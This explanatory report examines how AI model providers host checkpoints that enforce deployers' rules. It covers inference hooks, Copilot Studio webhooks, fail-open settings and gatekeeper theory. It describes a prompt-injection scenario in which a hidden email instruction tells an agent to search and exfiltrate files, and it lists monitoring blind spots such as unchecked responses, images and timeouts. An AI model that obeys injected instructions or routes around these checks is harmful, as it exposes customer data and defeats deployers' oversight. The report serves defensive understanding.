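# Model providers as chokepoints for enforcing other organizations' rules on AI use

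## What does it mean for a model provider to enforce someone else's rules?

A model provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own or rented servers and sells access to it, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Many of its customers are deployers, which are organizations that use a model in their own business, such as a hospital that uses one to summarize patient notes. Deployers have rules about what their staff may do with data, and regulators impose more. Since 2024, model providers have been adding points in their own systems where these rules can be enforced. If a bank forbids its staff to paste card numbers into a chat, the provider's servers can stop the message, even though the provider did not write the rule or judge that the message broke it.

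The stakes are higher with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over many steps. Each request an agent makes to use a tool, such as to search a database or send an email, is a tool call. A chatbot that misreads a question gives a bad answer, but an agent may also act on its mistake, for example by sending a stranger's bank statement to the wrong person.

### Why the requests pass through the provider

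A large AI model is a file of many billions of numbers, and running it takes racks of specialized chips. The leading providers mostly keep that file private and sell access to the model, so the program on an employee's laptop sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. Each request to run the model on the conversation so far is called an inference request. An agent's task takes many of these requests, because the program has to send the result of each tool call back to the model to find out what to do next. Each request normally includes the whole conversation, so anyone who can inspect the requests can follow the work from start to finish.

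This makes the provider's servers a chokepoint, meaning a place that much activity must pass through, so whoever controls it can watch or stop that activity. A deployer could put its checks on staff laptops instead, but then somebody has to install and maintain software on every device. Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview* presents avoiding this work as the advantage of checking on Anthropic's own infrastructure, since one setup covers the whole organization and employees' devices need nothing new.

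Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of sending requests directly to Anthropic's own servers, a distinction Anthropic makes in its setup instructions. If a deployer downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own machines, no outside provider handles the requests.

### A bank and its agent

A fictional bank's staff use an agent that can read their email, query the customer database and send messages. Each element of this example is ordinary. OpenAI listed the Spanish bank BBVA among its business customers in *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude gained the ability to send email through Microsoft 365 in July 2026, but the customer's administrators must turn it on.

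The bank also pays a security vendor, a company that sells inspection and blocking services to deployers. The vendor runs a security server, which evaluates the agent's requests.

A customer writes in to dispute an overdraft fee, and an employee tells the agent to deal with it. The first inference request carries that instruction, and the model responds with a tool call to search the mailbox. The agent program runs the search and sends the customer's email back to the model in a second request. The model then makes a tool call to look up the customer's account record, but the database query is too broad, and the third request brings back forty customers' records. The model drafts a reply, pastes in all forty records and makes a tool call to send it.

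The provider's system then holds the tool call and passes the conversation to the vendor's server, which can return only "allow" or "deny". In this case it returns "deny", so the email is not sent. The point on the provider's servers where the tool call waited is a provider-hosted checkpoint.

### Writing a rule, deciding a case, carrying out the decision

Stopping that email involved three separate jobs. The bank wrote a rule that no message to a customer may contain another customer's data. The vendor's server classified the draft as a violation. The provider acted on that decision by refusing to run the tool call. People who say that a provider "enforces" a rule often don't distinguish these jobs, which makes it sound as if the provider set the bank's data policy or read the email and disapproved of it.

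Security engineers have long separated making access decisions from enforcing them. NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines a policy decision point as the component that "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies", and a policy enforcement point as the one that carries out those decisions. Network engineers were using the same division around 2000. In the simplest version, a device on the network sent all the relevant information to a separate server, waited for a decision, and carried it out. Usually one organization owned both components, but at the bank, the enforcement point belongs to another company, which also built the model.

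Anthropic sells this division of labour under the name inference hooks. Its launch announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), told customers that "Your DLP server makes the call to block or allow". Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving an organization and can stop it. The announcement also says that Claude enforces the decision, which is a little misleading. Anthropic's technical documentation, also titled *Inference hooks*, says that the company's servers do the blocking and that a denied request never reaches the model. A block on the server therefore works regardless of what the model would have done, whereas a rule that a bank typed into the model's instructions could fail if the model misunderstood it or was tricked into ignoring it.

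A block keeps sensitive data, such as a card number, from the model but not from the model provider. The Next Web, in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data*, wrote that with the new feature "the data stays inside the enterprise perimeter." That is wrong by Anthropic's own account, because the check happens after the request has reached Anthropic, and a message that a hook blocks on the claude.ai website stays in the stored conversation.

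A provider has some influence over a customer's rules even if it writes none of them, because whoever builds the checkpoint determines which decisions it can carry out. Anthropic's checkpoint accepts only two decisions, allow or deny. Suppose the bank wants to let messages through with all but the last four digits of each account number blacked out. That rule is sensible, but the checkpoint cannot apply it because Anthropic does not support rewriting prompts. The bank has to refuse the message instead and ask the employee to try again.

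### Where the rules come from

The customer is the most obvious source of such rules. Many companies already use Microsoft's software to mark documents with sensitivity labels such as "confidential" or "board only". Since 2 December 2026, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, with some exceptions, have been able to block Claude from reading files and email that carry labels they choose. In *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*, Anthropic calls this a best-effort filter that depends on the labels Microsoft reports, and warns customers not to let it replace their own access controls. The customer writes the rule, and Anthropic's software looks up the label and applies the rule itself, without a security server. Presumably no outside server is needed because matching a label takes very little judgement.

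Security vendors bring their own rules. Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, connected its AI security product to Claude in August 2026. The product blocks threats such as malicious links and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an AI system will read and obey them. The bank buys the tests for what counts as an injection or a dangerous link, much as it buys antivirus software, and relies on the vendor to keep them up to date.

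The same product also applies the customer's own data rules. It searches prompts for Social Security numbers and card numbers, and it can compare them with the bank's customer records, which should reduce false alarms from digits that only look like an account number. A deny verdict may therefore rest on either the bank's rule or the vendor's. Palo Alto Networks' product announcement includes no figures on how often the verdicts are right.

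Regulators' rules reach the checkpoint less directly. US securities rules, for instance, require brokerage firms to keep copies of communications about their business for at least three years. If the bank has a brokerage arm, that duty covers emails its agent sends to clients. OpenAI has said its compliance tools help customers meet requirements including those of FINRA, which oversees American brokers; HIPAA, the US health privacy law; and GDPR, the European data protection law. But such rules bind the bank, and regulators have no direct access to the checkpoint, so someone at the bank or the vendor has to turn the legal text into instructions a computer can follow.

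Record-keeping rules are easy enough to translate into software. Anthropic describes a setup in which the security server saves a copy of every conversation as it arrives and always answers "allow", so a checkpoint can help a company follow a rule without blocking anything. Other laws don't translate well. GDPR, for example, tells companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Software can count the account numbers in an email, but it cannot easily tell whether the recipient needed them. The security server runs the bank's best guess at a test for the law, and a message can pass that test and still be illegal.

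All these rules differ from the provider's usage policy, which sets out what its models may be used for. An employee who asks the agent to write a convincing scam letter is a problem for the provider whether or not the bank has a rule against it. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic announced a system for detecting misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, and said that some of the misuse it sees involves login details stolen from business customers. Anthropic decides what that system looks for, whereas with inference hooks the bank decides what to look for, whom to exempt and whether to have the check at all.

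### From records to vetoes

Model providers went from keeping records to blocking requests in about two years. On 18 July 2024, OpenAI launched its Enterprise Compliance API, which lets a customer's software fetch a time-stamped record of conversations and uploaded files. It also launched eight connections to outside compliance products. A bank could audit the record and delete sensitive data from it, but only after an employee had already sent the data. Anthropic offers similar records and opened them to a batch of outside tools in May 2026 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude*, 2026).

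In September 2025 Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, began sending an agent's planned actions to an outside monitoring system before the agent carries them out. Customers choose the system, which can be Microsoft's own, another vendor's or one they have built. It can approve or block the plan, but if it doesn't respond within one second, the agent proceeds. In Microsoft's example, which is very close to the bank's, the outside system stops an agent from sending an email that reveals too much.

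Anthropic launched inference hooks on 5 August 2026, which moved the check earlier still, to before the model reads the prompt. Until then, its only built-in way to block in real time ran on users' own machines, inside its programming tool Claude Code. The launch version also checked the results that tools sent back. Anthropic has since added an option to check tool calls before they run, which the bank would need to stop its email. Inference hooks left beta on 5 November, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026).

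Nearly all of this information comes from the companies selling the products. Their announcements and manuals are good evidence of what the checkpoints are built to do, but they provide almost no evidence of how many deployers use the checkpoints or how much harm they prevent.

### What is at stake

This arrangement lets the bank apply one policy to thousands of employees and their agents without changing anything on their laptops. But the bank has to trust the provider to send the vendor's server everything it should and to act on the server's answer, and it may have few ways to find out if the provider stops doing so. The vendor also depends on the provider, since it can only judge what the provider passes on. If most large companies buy from the same few providers, those providers end up controlling how rules are enforced on much of the world's office work, and it is not obvious what keeps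 them from using that position for their own benefit.

Governments will also notice that so many conversations pass through model providers, which can stop them. Courts may want the records, and officials may want to add their own rules. A checkpoint built to enforce a bank's data policy might work very well for enforcing those rules too.

If the check fails and forty customers' records go out, the bank can blame the vendor's server, the vendor can blame what the provider sent it, and the provider can blame the bank's settings. Somebody has to pay the customers, but it is unclear who. It is also unclear whether the bank's managers will answer for their agents more than before, because they now have a log and a veto, or less, because they can always blame another company.

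## How does a check hosted by the provider work?

Forty customers' records could leave the bank because the vendor's server wrongly approved the email, because it responded too late, or because the bank had exempted that employee from checking. Anthropic's documentation for inference hooks shows where each of these could happen. The product has changed a lot since its launch in August, so older descriptions are partly wrong.

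### Six checks on one email

The employee types the instruction about the overdraft fee into Claude, which sends the text to Anthropic's servers. Before running the model, those servers send the conversation so far to a web address that the bank's administrator has entered in the settings. The vendor's security server at that address returns a verdict, and the model processes the prompt only if the verdict is "allow".

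Anthropic runs this check at two kinds of moment, which it calls events. The prompt event comes before every inference request, including the ones the agent program sends without anybody typing. The tool call event comes after the model has asked to use a tool and before the tool runs. The bank's task therefore goes through six checks:

1. Prompt: the employee's instruction. Allow.
2. Tool call: search the mailbox. Allow.
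3. Prompt: the conversation plus the customer's email. Allow.
4. Tool call: look up the account. Allow.
5. Prompt: the conversation plus forty customers' records. Allow.
6. Tool call: send the reply with all forty records in it. Deny.

The third check is the one that could catch prompt injection. The employee's instruction is harmless, but the customer's email comes from outside the bank, and the server can examine it before the model does. Levi (2026), in *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, considers this the most interesting property of the product and argues that a security server that scans only the user's newest message leaves much of what it receives unused.

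The server could already have blocked the forty records at the fifth check. It allows them because the bank's rule applies to messages to customers, and nobody has written a message yet. A stricter bank might also limit how many records an agent can load at once. That would stop the task earlier, but it would also stop an employee with a good reason to compare forty accounts.

The tool call event is optional, and Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* says it is on by default in a new configuration. A bank that set up its hooks at launch, before Anthropic added the event, should probably check whether the event is on. If it is off, the email goes out, and information about it reaches the server only if the agent program sends another inference request afterwards.

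Anyone who found the security server's address could send it fake conversations, so Anthropic signs each message. Anthropic and the bank share a secret key, which Anthropic uses to compute a code from the message's identifier, the time and the exact contents. If the server repeats the calculation and gets the same code, the message came from somebody who holds the key, and nobody altered it on the way. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* tells vendors to reject a message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off, which limits how long an attacker could reuse a captured message. The signature covers only messages that arrive, so the bank can't tell from it whether Anthropic sent all the messages it should have.

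When the server denies the email, it can attach a reason of up to 500 characters. The employee sees that reason, followed by a standing note from the bank's administrators with information such as whom to ask for an exception. Levi recommends giving a reason the employee can act on, like "Remove the customer account numbers and resend", rather than an error code that only the security team understands. Any text Claude wrote before the tool call stays on the screen.

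One verdict covers all the tool calls in a response. If the response had contained one call to send the email and another to add a harmless note to the customer's file, the denial would have blocked both.

If the employee pastes a card number into the chat and the server denies the message, the next request will still contain the number, because each request includes the whole conversation. A server that examines the full conversation will therefore keep denying requests until the employee edits the original message to remove the number or starts a new chat.

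### What the security server receives

For a prompt event, the server receives the conversation as the user sees it, including tool calls, their results and the text of attached documents. It also receives the name of the Claude application, usually the name of the model, and the user's email address if Anthropic has one. Anthropic doesn't shorten long conversations, so a message to the server can be as large as about 10 megabytes.

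Anthropic never sends the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before the conversation starts), the definitions that tell the model what each tool does, or Claude's hidden reasoning. It also omits the raw contents of files and images. If the bank's customer had attached a photograph of a bank card, the server could detect that there was an image but could not read the card number. Anthropic's list of limitations gives a screenshot of a document as an example of uninspected content.

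The missing reasoning matters more for some rules than for others. An email containing forty customers' records breaks the bank's data rule whether Claude misread the request or obeyed an attacker. But a vendor that wants to detect attackers has to infer the agent's intent from its words and actions.

The message for a tool call event is much shorter. It contains only the model's latest response, including the proposed tool calls and their inputs, because the server already received the earlier conversation with the preceding prompt. If a rule depends on both the conversation and the response, the vendor has to store the earlier message and match the two by session number. In the bank's case, the draft email includes the recipient and the forty records, so the server may not need anything else.

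Anthropic labels each proposed call with who runs or provides the tool, such as Anthropic itself, an outside company or the customer's own program. The label doesn't show the vendor what the tool can reach, and Anthropic warns that "third party" does not mean it has vetted the tool. When a tool runs on the employee's own computer, the server can deny a call before it starts. If the server allows the call, the exchange with the tool never passes through Anthropic, so the server gets the result only when the program sends it back to the model.

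Neither event covers the model's final answer to the user. If Claude listed the forty records in its answer without calling a tool, nothing would block them. Levi reported in August that Anthropic planned to add a check on responses, but the overview from late November still marks the response as unchecked. The server receives the answer only with the next prompt, if there is one, after the employee has already read it.

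### When no verdict arrives

Anthropic waits five seconds for a verdict by default, and an administrator can choose any limit from a thousandth of a second to ten seconds. The limit covers connecting to the server, sending the conversation and getting the verdict back. If the connection attempt fails, Anthropic tries once more after a tenth of a second.

A late answer, an error message or a reply in the wrong format counts as a failure. A failure is not a denial, even if the server crashed while processing a suspicious email. The bank chooses in advance whether the system will fail open, which lets the request through unchecked, or fail closed, which means Anthropic blocks it.

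When an administrator first saves the settings, the default is to fail open, so requests go through unchecked if the security server fails. There is a decent argument for this, since failing closed would block everyone at the bank from using Claude whenever the server failed. But a bank that never changes the default has no check during those failures. Levi calls this choice the most important security decision in the product, which seems right to me because none of the bank's rules apply to a request that isn't checked.

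The check is also more likely to fail on large requests. Many web servers refuse messages larger than one megabyte by default, and long conversations with big attachments can exceed that limit. Anthropic counts the refusal as a failure, so if the check is set to fail open, those conversations reach the model unchecked. Anthropic and Levi warn administrators about this, and raising the limit fixes it.

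Anthropic says it will add new kinds of event, which raise a similar problem. It instructs vendors to return "allow" for any kind their software doesn't recognize, because an error would count as a failure. A new check will therefore let everything through until the vendor updates its server.

If the server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it, a mechanism engineers call a circuit breaker. Until checking resumes, the bank's failure setting applies to every request that Anthropic would otherwise have sent for checking, so either all of them go through or Claude stops working for those employees. In August an administrator had to turn checking back on. Now Anthropic starts sending test messages after ten minutes, at most about one a minute, and resumes checking once it gets a valid verdict. If anyone at the bank has changed the hook settings in the meantime, these tests stop and an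 administrator has to step in.

The bank can look up some of this afterwards. Under fail open, Anthropic's activity log has an entry for each request that went through because no verdict arrived. While the breaker is open, however, the log has only one entry, for when the breaker tripped, and Anthropic does not record the automatic recovery. The bank can tell from this log when the gap began, but not when it ended or how many requests went through. The vendor's records should at least show when messages started arriving again.

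### Which requests get checked

A company that turned on blocking for ten thousand employees at once would probably discover its badly written rules through a large number of complaints. Anthropic offers several less disruptive ways to start, but each leaves some requests unblocked.

In shadow mode, the server receives real conversations and returns verdicts, but Anthropic ignores the denials. Before the bank stops any emails, it can count how many it would have stopped and read some of them. Employees may notice a delay but nothing else.

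The bank can also have Anthropic check only a percentage of requests. Anthropic chooses at random once per turn of a conversation, so it might check an employee's first question and skip the second. Skipped requests go ahead even if the bank has chosen to fail closed, because that setting applies only when a check is attempted and fails.

Finally, the bank can exempt people by role, such as fraud investigators who handle stolen card numbers. Or it can check only the roles it selects, which suits a trial in one department. In that case, Anthropic doesn't check account owners or requests that don't come from an individual member, such as conversations with Claude in Slack, the workplace chat program.

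Beyond these settings, the product itself has limits. Anthropic offers inference hooks only to organizations on its Enterprise plan. They cover Claude on the web, in the desktop and phone apps, in Claude Code and in several other programs, but not the following:

- software that a company builds on Anthropic's programming interface, the Claude Platform;
- Claude as sold through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud;
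- some jobs that Anthropic runs for the customer, such as hosted security scans and reviews of code;
- a small share of tool calls in voice conversations, for which Anthropic advises customers not to rely on hooks alone;
- calls to some of Claude's own minor tools, such as the one that tells it the local time, although these appear in the next prompt event if there is one.

The first of these is probably the largest gap for a bank. If the bank builds its own customer-service agent on the Claude Platform, its inference hooks don't apply to that agent, so it has to build a check into its own software. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that customers could enforce policy on "every prompt", but this is true only for the products and people inside these limits.

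### An illustrative day at the bank

To illustrate how the settings combine with invented figures, suppose the bank's staff and agents make 200,000 inference requests a day. Excluded roles account for 2% of them, and 0.5% of the remaining calls to the security server fail. Of the requests the server checks, 0.1% break the bank's rule. The server catches 95% of those and wrongly denies 0.5% of the requests that follow the rule.

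| What happens | Calculation | Requests |
|---|---|---:|
| Excluded, so never checked | 2% of 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Check fails | 0.5% of 196,000 | 980 |
| Server returns a verdict | 196,000 − 980 | 195,020 |
| Rightly denied | 95% of the 195 that break the rule | 185 |
| Missed | the other 5% | 10 |
| Wrongly denied | 0.5% of 194,825 | 974 |

If the system fails open, 4,980 requests go through unchecked. At the same 0.1% rate, about five of them would break the rule. The server misses another ten violations among the requests it does check, so the bank stops roughly 93% of its violations.

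The employees' experience is worse, because only 185 of the 1,159 denials are right. About five out of six people who see the blocked message have done nothing wrong. Violations are so rare that wrong denials can outnumber right ones even when the classifier (the software that sorts requests into violations and harmless ones) has a small error rate on harmless requests. For right denials to outnumber wrong ones, the classifier would have to misjudge fewer than about one harmless request in a thousand. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would stop only ten more violations a day.

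A bank has a much better reason to fail closed if it worries about outages than if it worries about occasional slow answers. If failures are spread through the day, failing closed would block all 980 requests whose check failed in order to stop about one violation, which seems hard to justify. But if the server went down for one hour of an eight-hour working day, failing open would let about 24,500 requests through unchecked. Around 25 of them would be violations, more than the bank would otherwise miss all day.

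The 0.1% rate for unchecked requests is also doubtful. A bank may exclude the people who handle the most sensitive data, and the check may fail on the conversations with the largest attachments, so the estimate of five unchecked violations could easily be too low.

### What an agent's task costs in time

Each check adds a delay, and agents need many checks. In another illustrative task, an agent goes through 40 rounds and makes one tool call in each. Every round needs one verdict on the prompt and one on the tool call, which makes 80. After the last tool result, the model needs one more inference request to write its final answer, and the verdict on that prompt brings the total to 81. At 0.3 seconds each, the checks add about 24 seconds.

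An extra 24 seconds hardly matters on a task that takes an hour, but if every verdict took nearly the full five seconds, the checks would add almost seven minutes. This limits how carefully the server can examine each request. Levi notes that a vendor using an AI model to judge conversations must be very fast or selective about what it inspects closely; otherwise it will rely on fail open. The server also has more to read each round because the conversation keeps getting longer.

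Wrong denials add up as well. If the server wrongly denied 0.5% of harmless requests, each independently, a harmless task with 81 checks would have a one in three chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.995⁸¹ ≈ 0.33). The true figure is probably lower, because the server has already allowed most of the text in each prompt, so its verdicts are not independent. Still, an error rate that a person chatting with Claude would rarely notice could make long tasks unreliable.

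### Microsoft checks the planned action

Microsoft's Copilot Studio also requests permission from an outside server, but only before tool calls. It sends the request through a webhook, an automatic message to another system's web address.

Microsoft sends different information from Anthropic. It includes the recent chat, the results of earlier tools, a description of the tool and the values the agent plans to pass to it. It can also include the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool. In Microsoft's sample message, a user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent's explanation is "User wants to notify customer". The planned email has a blind copy going to an address at evil.com. The explanation looks innocent, so a server would need to read the address field to catch the leak.

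Customers can't choose which of these data Copilot Studio shares, according to Microsoft's launch announcement of September 2025. A bank that doesn't want its vendor to receive chat history has to leave the feature off.

Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance agent automatically processes everything sent to an invoice mailbox. An attacker's email includes hidden instructions to search the company's files for sensitive information and send back the results. Copilot Studio passes the planned search to the outside server, in this case Microsoft's own security product, Defender. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never finds anything to send. The scenario shows how the check works, but Microsoft does not report how often Defender catches such attacks or blocks legitimate work.

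Copilot Studio gives the server one second to answer, a fifth of Anthropic's default, and Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when the server misses that limit. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, an administrator can choose between "Allow the agent to respond", which is the default, and "Block the query" for a late answer or an error. A setup guide from Pangea, a security vendor, labels these options fail-open and fail-closed. But a note in the same Microsoft instructions and the guide for developers both say that the agent goes ahead if it has no decision within a second. A bank that needs to fail closed should test the blocking option before relying on it.

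It is also unclear whether the feature is finished. In a notice reposted by Itelio, Microsoft said it would be generally available on 10 December 2025. Yet *Control 1.8*, part of a set of security recommendations for American financial firms, still described connections to outside vendors as a preview in May 2026. It advised regulated firms to choose "Block the query" and, until the preview ended, not to use outside vendors' servers for agents that handle customer data. The check also skips what Microsoft calls classic agents, which don't use a model to plan their steps.

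### Filters and records

In most other products with a live check, the platform's own software decides. Levi's review of 16 August 2026 lists three examples. Google's Model Armor screens traffic in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. Microsoft's Purview can block prompts to its Copilot assistant that contain sensitive data. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails does similar work for companies that build software on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In each case the customer adjusts the settings and the platform applies them. Anthropic's filter for sensitivity labels works this way too.

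This kind of filter doesn't need to send the conversation to another company, and the customer doesn't need to run a server. But the customer can only write rules that the platform's settings can express. With an outside server, the bank could use its customer database to check that every account number in a draft email belongs to the recipient. A general filter for account numbers would stop the forty records, but it might also stop a proper reply that quotes the recipient's own account number.

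Levi writes that Anthropic went further than any of these by letting the customer's own server decide. That seems to have been true in August for checks that run before the model reads a prompt. But Levi leaves out Copilot Studio, which by then had been sending planned actions to servers chosen by the customer for eleven months.

According to Levi, ChatGPT Enterprise had no live check of this kind in August, only records from OpenAI's Compliance API. Anthropic provides two types of records, according to Help Net Security. One contains chats, uploaded files and projects from Claude Enterprise. The other lists events such as logins and changes to settings, and also covers the Claude Platform, which inference hooks don't cover. Anthropic reported more than 100 connections to outside security and compliance products in a later update to *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools*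 (2026).

Reviewing records afterward can't stop the bank's email, but it has no five-second limit. An investigator can spend a day on one conversation, or search a month of conversations for a pattern that no single request would reveal.

| System | Who decides | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic inference hooks | A server run by the customer or its vendor | Before each inference request and, if switched on, before tool calls run | The conversation as the user sees it; for tool calls, only the latest response |
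| Copilot Studio webhook | A server run by the customer, a vendor or Microsoft | Before each tool call | Recent chat, earlier tool results, the planned action and the agent's explanation |
| Google Model Armor | Google's software, using the customer's settings | As traffic passes through Google's servers | Gemini Enterprise traffic |
| Microsoft Purview | Microsoft's software, using the customer's settings | When a user submits a prompt | Prompts to Copilot |
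| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon's software, using the customer's settings | As requests pass through Bedrock | Traffic from software built on Bedrock |
| OpenAI and Anthropic compliance records | The customer's staff or software | After the conversation | Stored conversations, files and activity logs |

Microsoft is also working on a version in which a person decides. The feature, which Microsoft (2026) listed in September, would pause chosen tool calls in Copilot Studio, such as sending an email or making a payment, and show someone what the agent is about to do. That person could approve the action once, approve it for the rest of the session or refuse it. In the bank's case, the employee would have a chance to notice the other thirty-nine customers.

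## What happened when other intermediaries were made to enforce rules?

Because good data on provider-hosted checkpoints is lacking, the best evidence comes from web hosts, payment firms and banks, which have done similar work for years. Researchers and journalists have recorded some of the results, and there is also a theory of when this kind of enforcement should work.

### Kraakman's four conditions

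Governments usually deter wrongdoing by punishing the wrongdoer. The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined another method, which is to penalize private parties who could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He called these parties gatekeepers. An accountant who can refuse to approve a client's false accounts is one example. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing this duty by law:

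1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties don't deter it.
2. Private gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that penalizing gatekeepers makes sense only if it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than alternatives such as direct liability, a condition that is very hard to establish. The case for penalizing model providers therefore depends partly on who the wrongdoer is. If a bank leaks data, regulators can punish it directly because it has a licence to lose and money to pay fines. The case is stronger when an attacker hides instructions in a customer's email, because the police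 may never identify the attacker.

The second condition is usually not met when the customer wants the check, because providers already have a reason to sell it. They have less reason to protect outsiders, such as a pensioner who receives a scam letter written with a chatbot.

The law can also accidentally weaken a gatekeeper's incentive to screen. Zittrain describes how CompuServe, an early online service, escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter in 1991 because a court believed it did no screening. Four years later, another court held its competitor Prodigy responsible for a user's post because Prodigy did screen. Until Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996, a company could be safer from liability if it screened nothing.

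Model providers do worst on the third condition. An employee whose message is blocked can paste the same text into a personal account, and a scammer can switch to a downloaded model. Zittrain describes a similar problem with file sharing. Grokster, a file-sharing company, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of file-sharing software. The newest programs often had no central service that a court could shut down.

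How much downloadable models matter depends on what the wrongdoer needs. A downloaded model can write a scam letter, but it can't search the bank's mailbox unless somebody connects it. An attacker who wants to steal records by tricking the bank's agent has to use the model the bank chose, so the checkpoint could still stop the attack.

Downloadable models can also have gatekeepers. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reported that payment firms helped push image models off Civitai, a model-hosting site, after people used the models to make sexual images of real people without consent.

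On the fourth condition, software makes checking easy, but mistakes can be serious. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to judge complicated conduct. A bouncer can block card numbers, but deciding whether a recipient needed an account number takes a chaperone. A model provider knows little about the bank's business, which is a good reason to let the bank's own server decide.

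### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a simpler test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It places responsibility on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider.

For the email with forty customers' records, that is almost certainly the bank. Its engineers could limit each database query to the customer whose complaint the agent is handling. They would need to do this only once, and it would work with any model, whereas a checkpoint has to recognize every bad email.

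A provider can, however, help protect all its customers from prompt injection by training its model to resist hidden instructions. It can also look for signs of stolen logins across many customers, while each bank sees only its own accounts. A rule that made the provider responsible for everything passing through its servers would therefore give it some duties that suit it and others that belong with another company.

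### Copyright takedowns

In 1998 the US Congress gave online hosts a way to avoid liability for their users' copyright infringement. Among other things, a host has to remove material promptly when a copyright owner sends a notice. The user can object with a counter-notice, and the host can then restore the material unless the owner sues.

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample of just over 1,800 removal requests from a set of 108 million covering six months of 2013, nearly all addressed to Google. They and a team of law students compared each request with the material it targeted and found that 28.4% raised substantive questions. In about one request in 25, the material clearly wasn't the copyrighted work. For example, one notice about a song by Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*.

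In a sample of requests to Google's image search, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of these. Without that person's requests, 36.8% were questionable.

A critic writing on a University of Akron blog objected that the main sample had only 1,826 requests, covered one search engine and might not have been properly random. The sample is large enough, since a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points even for a population of 108 million. The reliance on Google does limit the findings, as Urban and colleagues acknowledge, and the data are now thirteen years old. The reviewers may have missed some errors, though, because they gave senders the benefit of the doubt in the 26% of cases where the targeted material had disappeared.

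The 28.4% is not the share of removals that were mistakes, because a questionable request may be valid and Google didn't grant every request. But when Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and notice senders, four services reported removing everything they were asked to remove.

The takedown system was still useful to copyright owners. More than two-thirds of the requests in the main sample concerned torrent or file-search sites, and owners described takedown as central to their enforcement because it is cheaper than suing. They were frustrated by foreign sites that ignored notices. The study did not measure how much piracy the removals prevented.

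Appeals hardly worked. Only one respondent reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices had none. Hosts said users were afraid of being sued. Search engines don't have to tell the affected website about a notice, and hosts that receive a valid counter-notice must wait at least ten days before restoring the material. John McCain's presidential campaign faced this delay in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its advertisements just before the election.

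### Card networks and game stores

In July 2025 payment companies changed which computer games people could find and buy, without any new law. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* gives the timeline. On 11 July Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop serving platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. On 15 July Steam, the dominant store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content". On 23 July itch.io, a smaller store for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing.

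Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that its payment processors had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, according to PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. That rule bans transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard, at its sole discretion, thinks may damage its brand.

Both companies could be telling the truth. Mastercard can penalize the banks that connect stores to its network, the banks pass the pressure to payment processors, and the processors pass it to the store. A rule can therefore reach the store without anyone at Mastercard looking at a game. Regulators sometimes create such chains deliberately. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes firms whose contracts must give them the right to inspect other companies, and which must punish violations. He warns that a badly designed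 system leaves these firms with unaccountable power.

It is hard to say how many of the targeted games the campaign stopped. Collective Shout said it had used tags to find almost 500 of them on Steam, but players assign those tags, sometimes as a joke. A PC Gamer journalist counted 456 removals after Steam's change, including duplicates, demos and unrelated games. In April, itch.io had already banned *No Mercy*, the game that started the campaign.

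The effect on other games was much broader. QBurgh's *Thousands of games have been censored from major platforms* reports that the two stores hid or removed more than 20,000 titles, including work by LGBTQIA+ developers. PC Gamer noted that the removed content was legal in the United States.

Itch.io explained in its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) why it went further than Steam. Steam approves every game before selling it, so it could pick out particular titles. Itch.io lets anyone publish, had more than two million product pages and didn't trust its users' tags, so it hid everything marked as adult while it investigated. A store that knows less about what it sells may therefore refuse much more. Itch.io also said that as a small company it had little ability to "push back".

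Itch.io gave developers no warning. Developers whose pages it removed permanently could reply to the notification email, but itch.io couldn't change the payment firms' rules. Even Valve said Mastercard would not talk to it directly. Itch.io restored free adult games to its search pages about a week later, while paid ones were to return more slowly, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025).

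### Banks and suspicious customers

Banks have to watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

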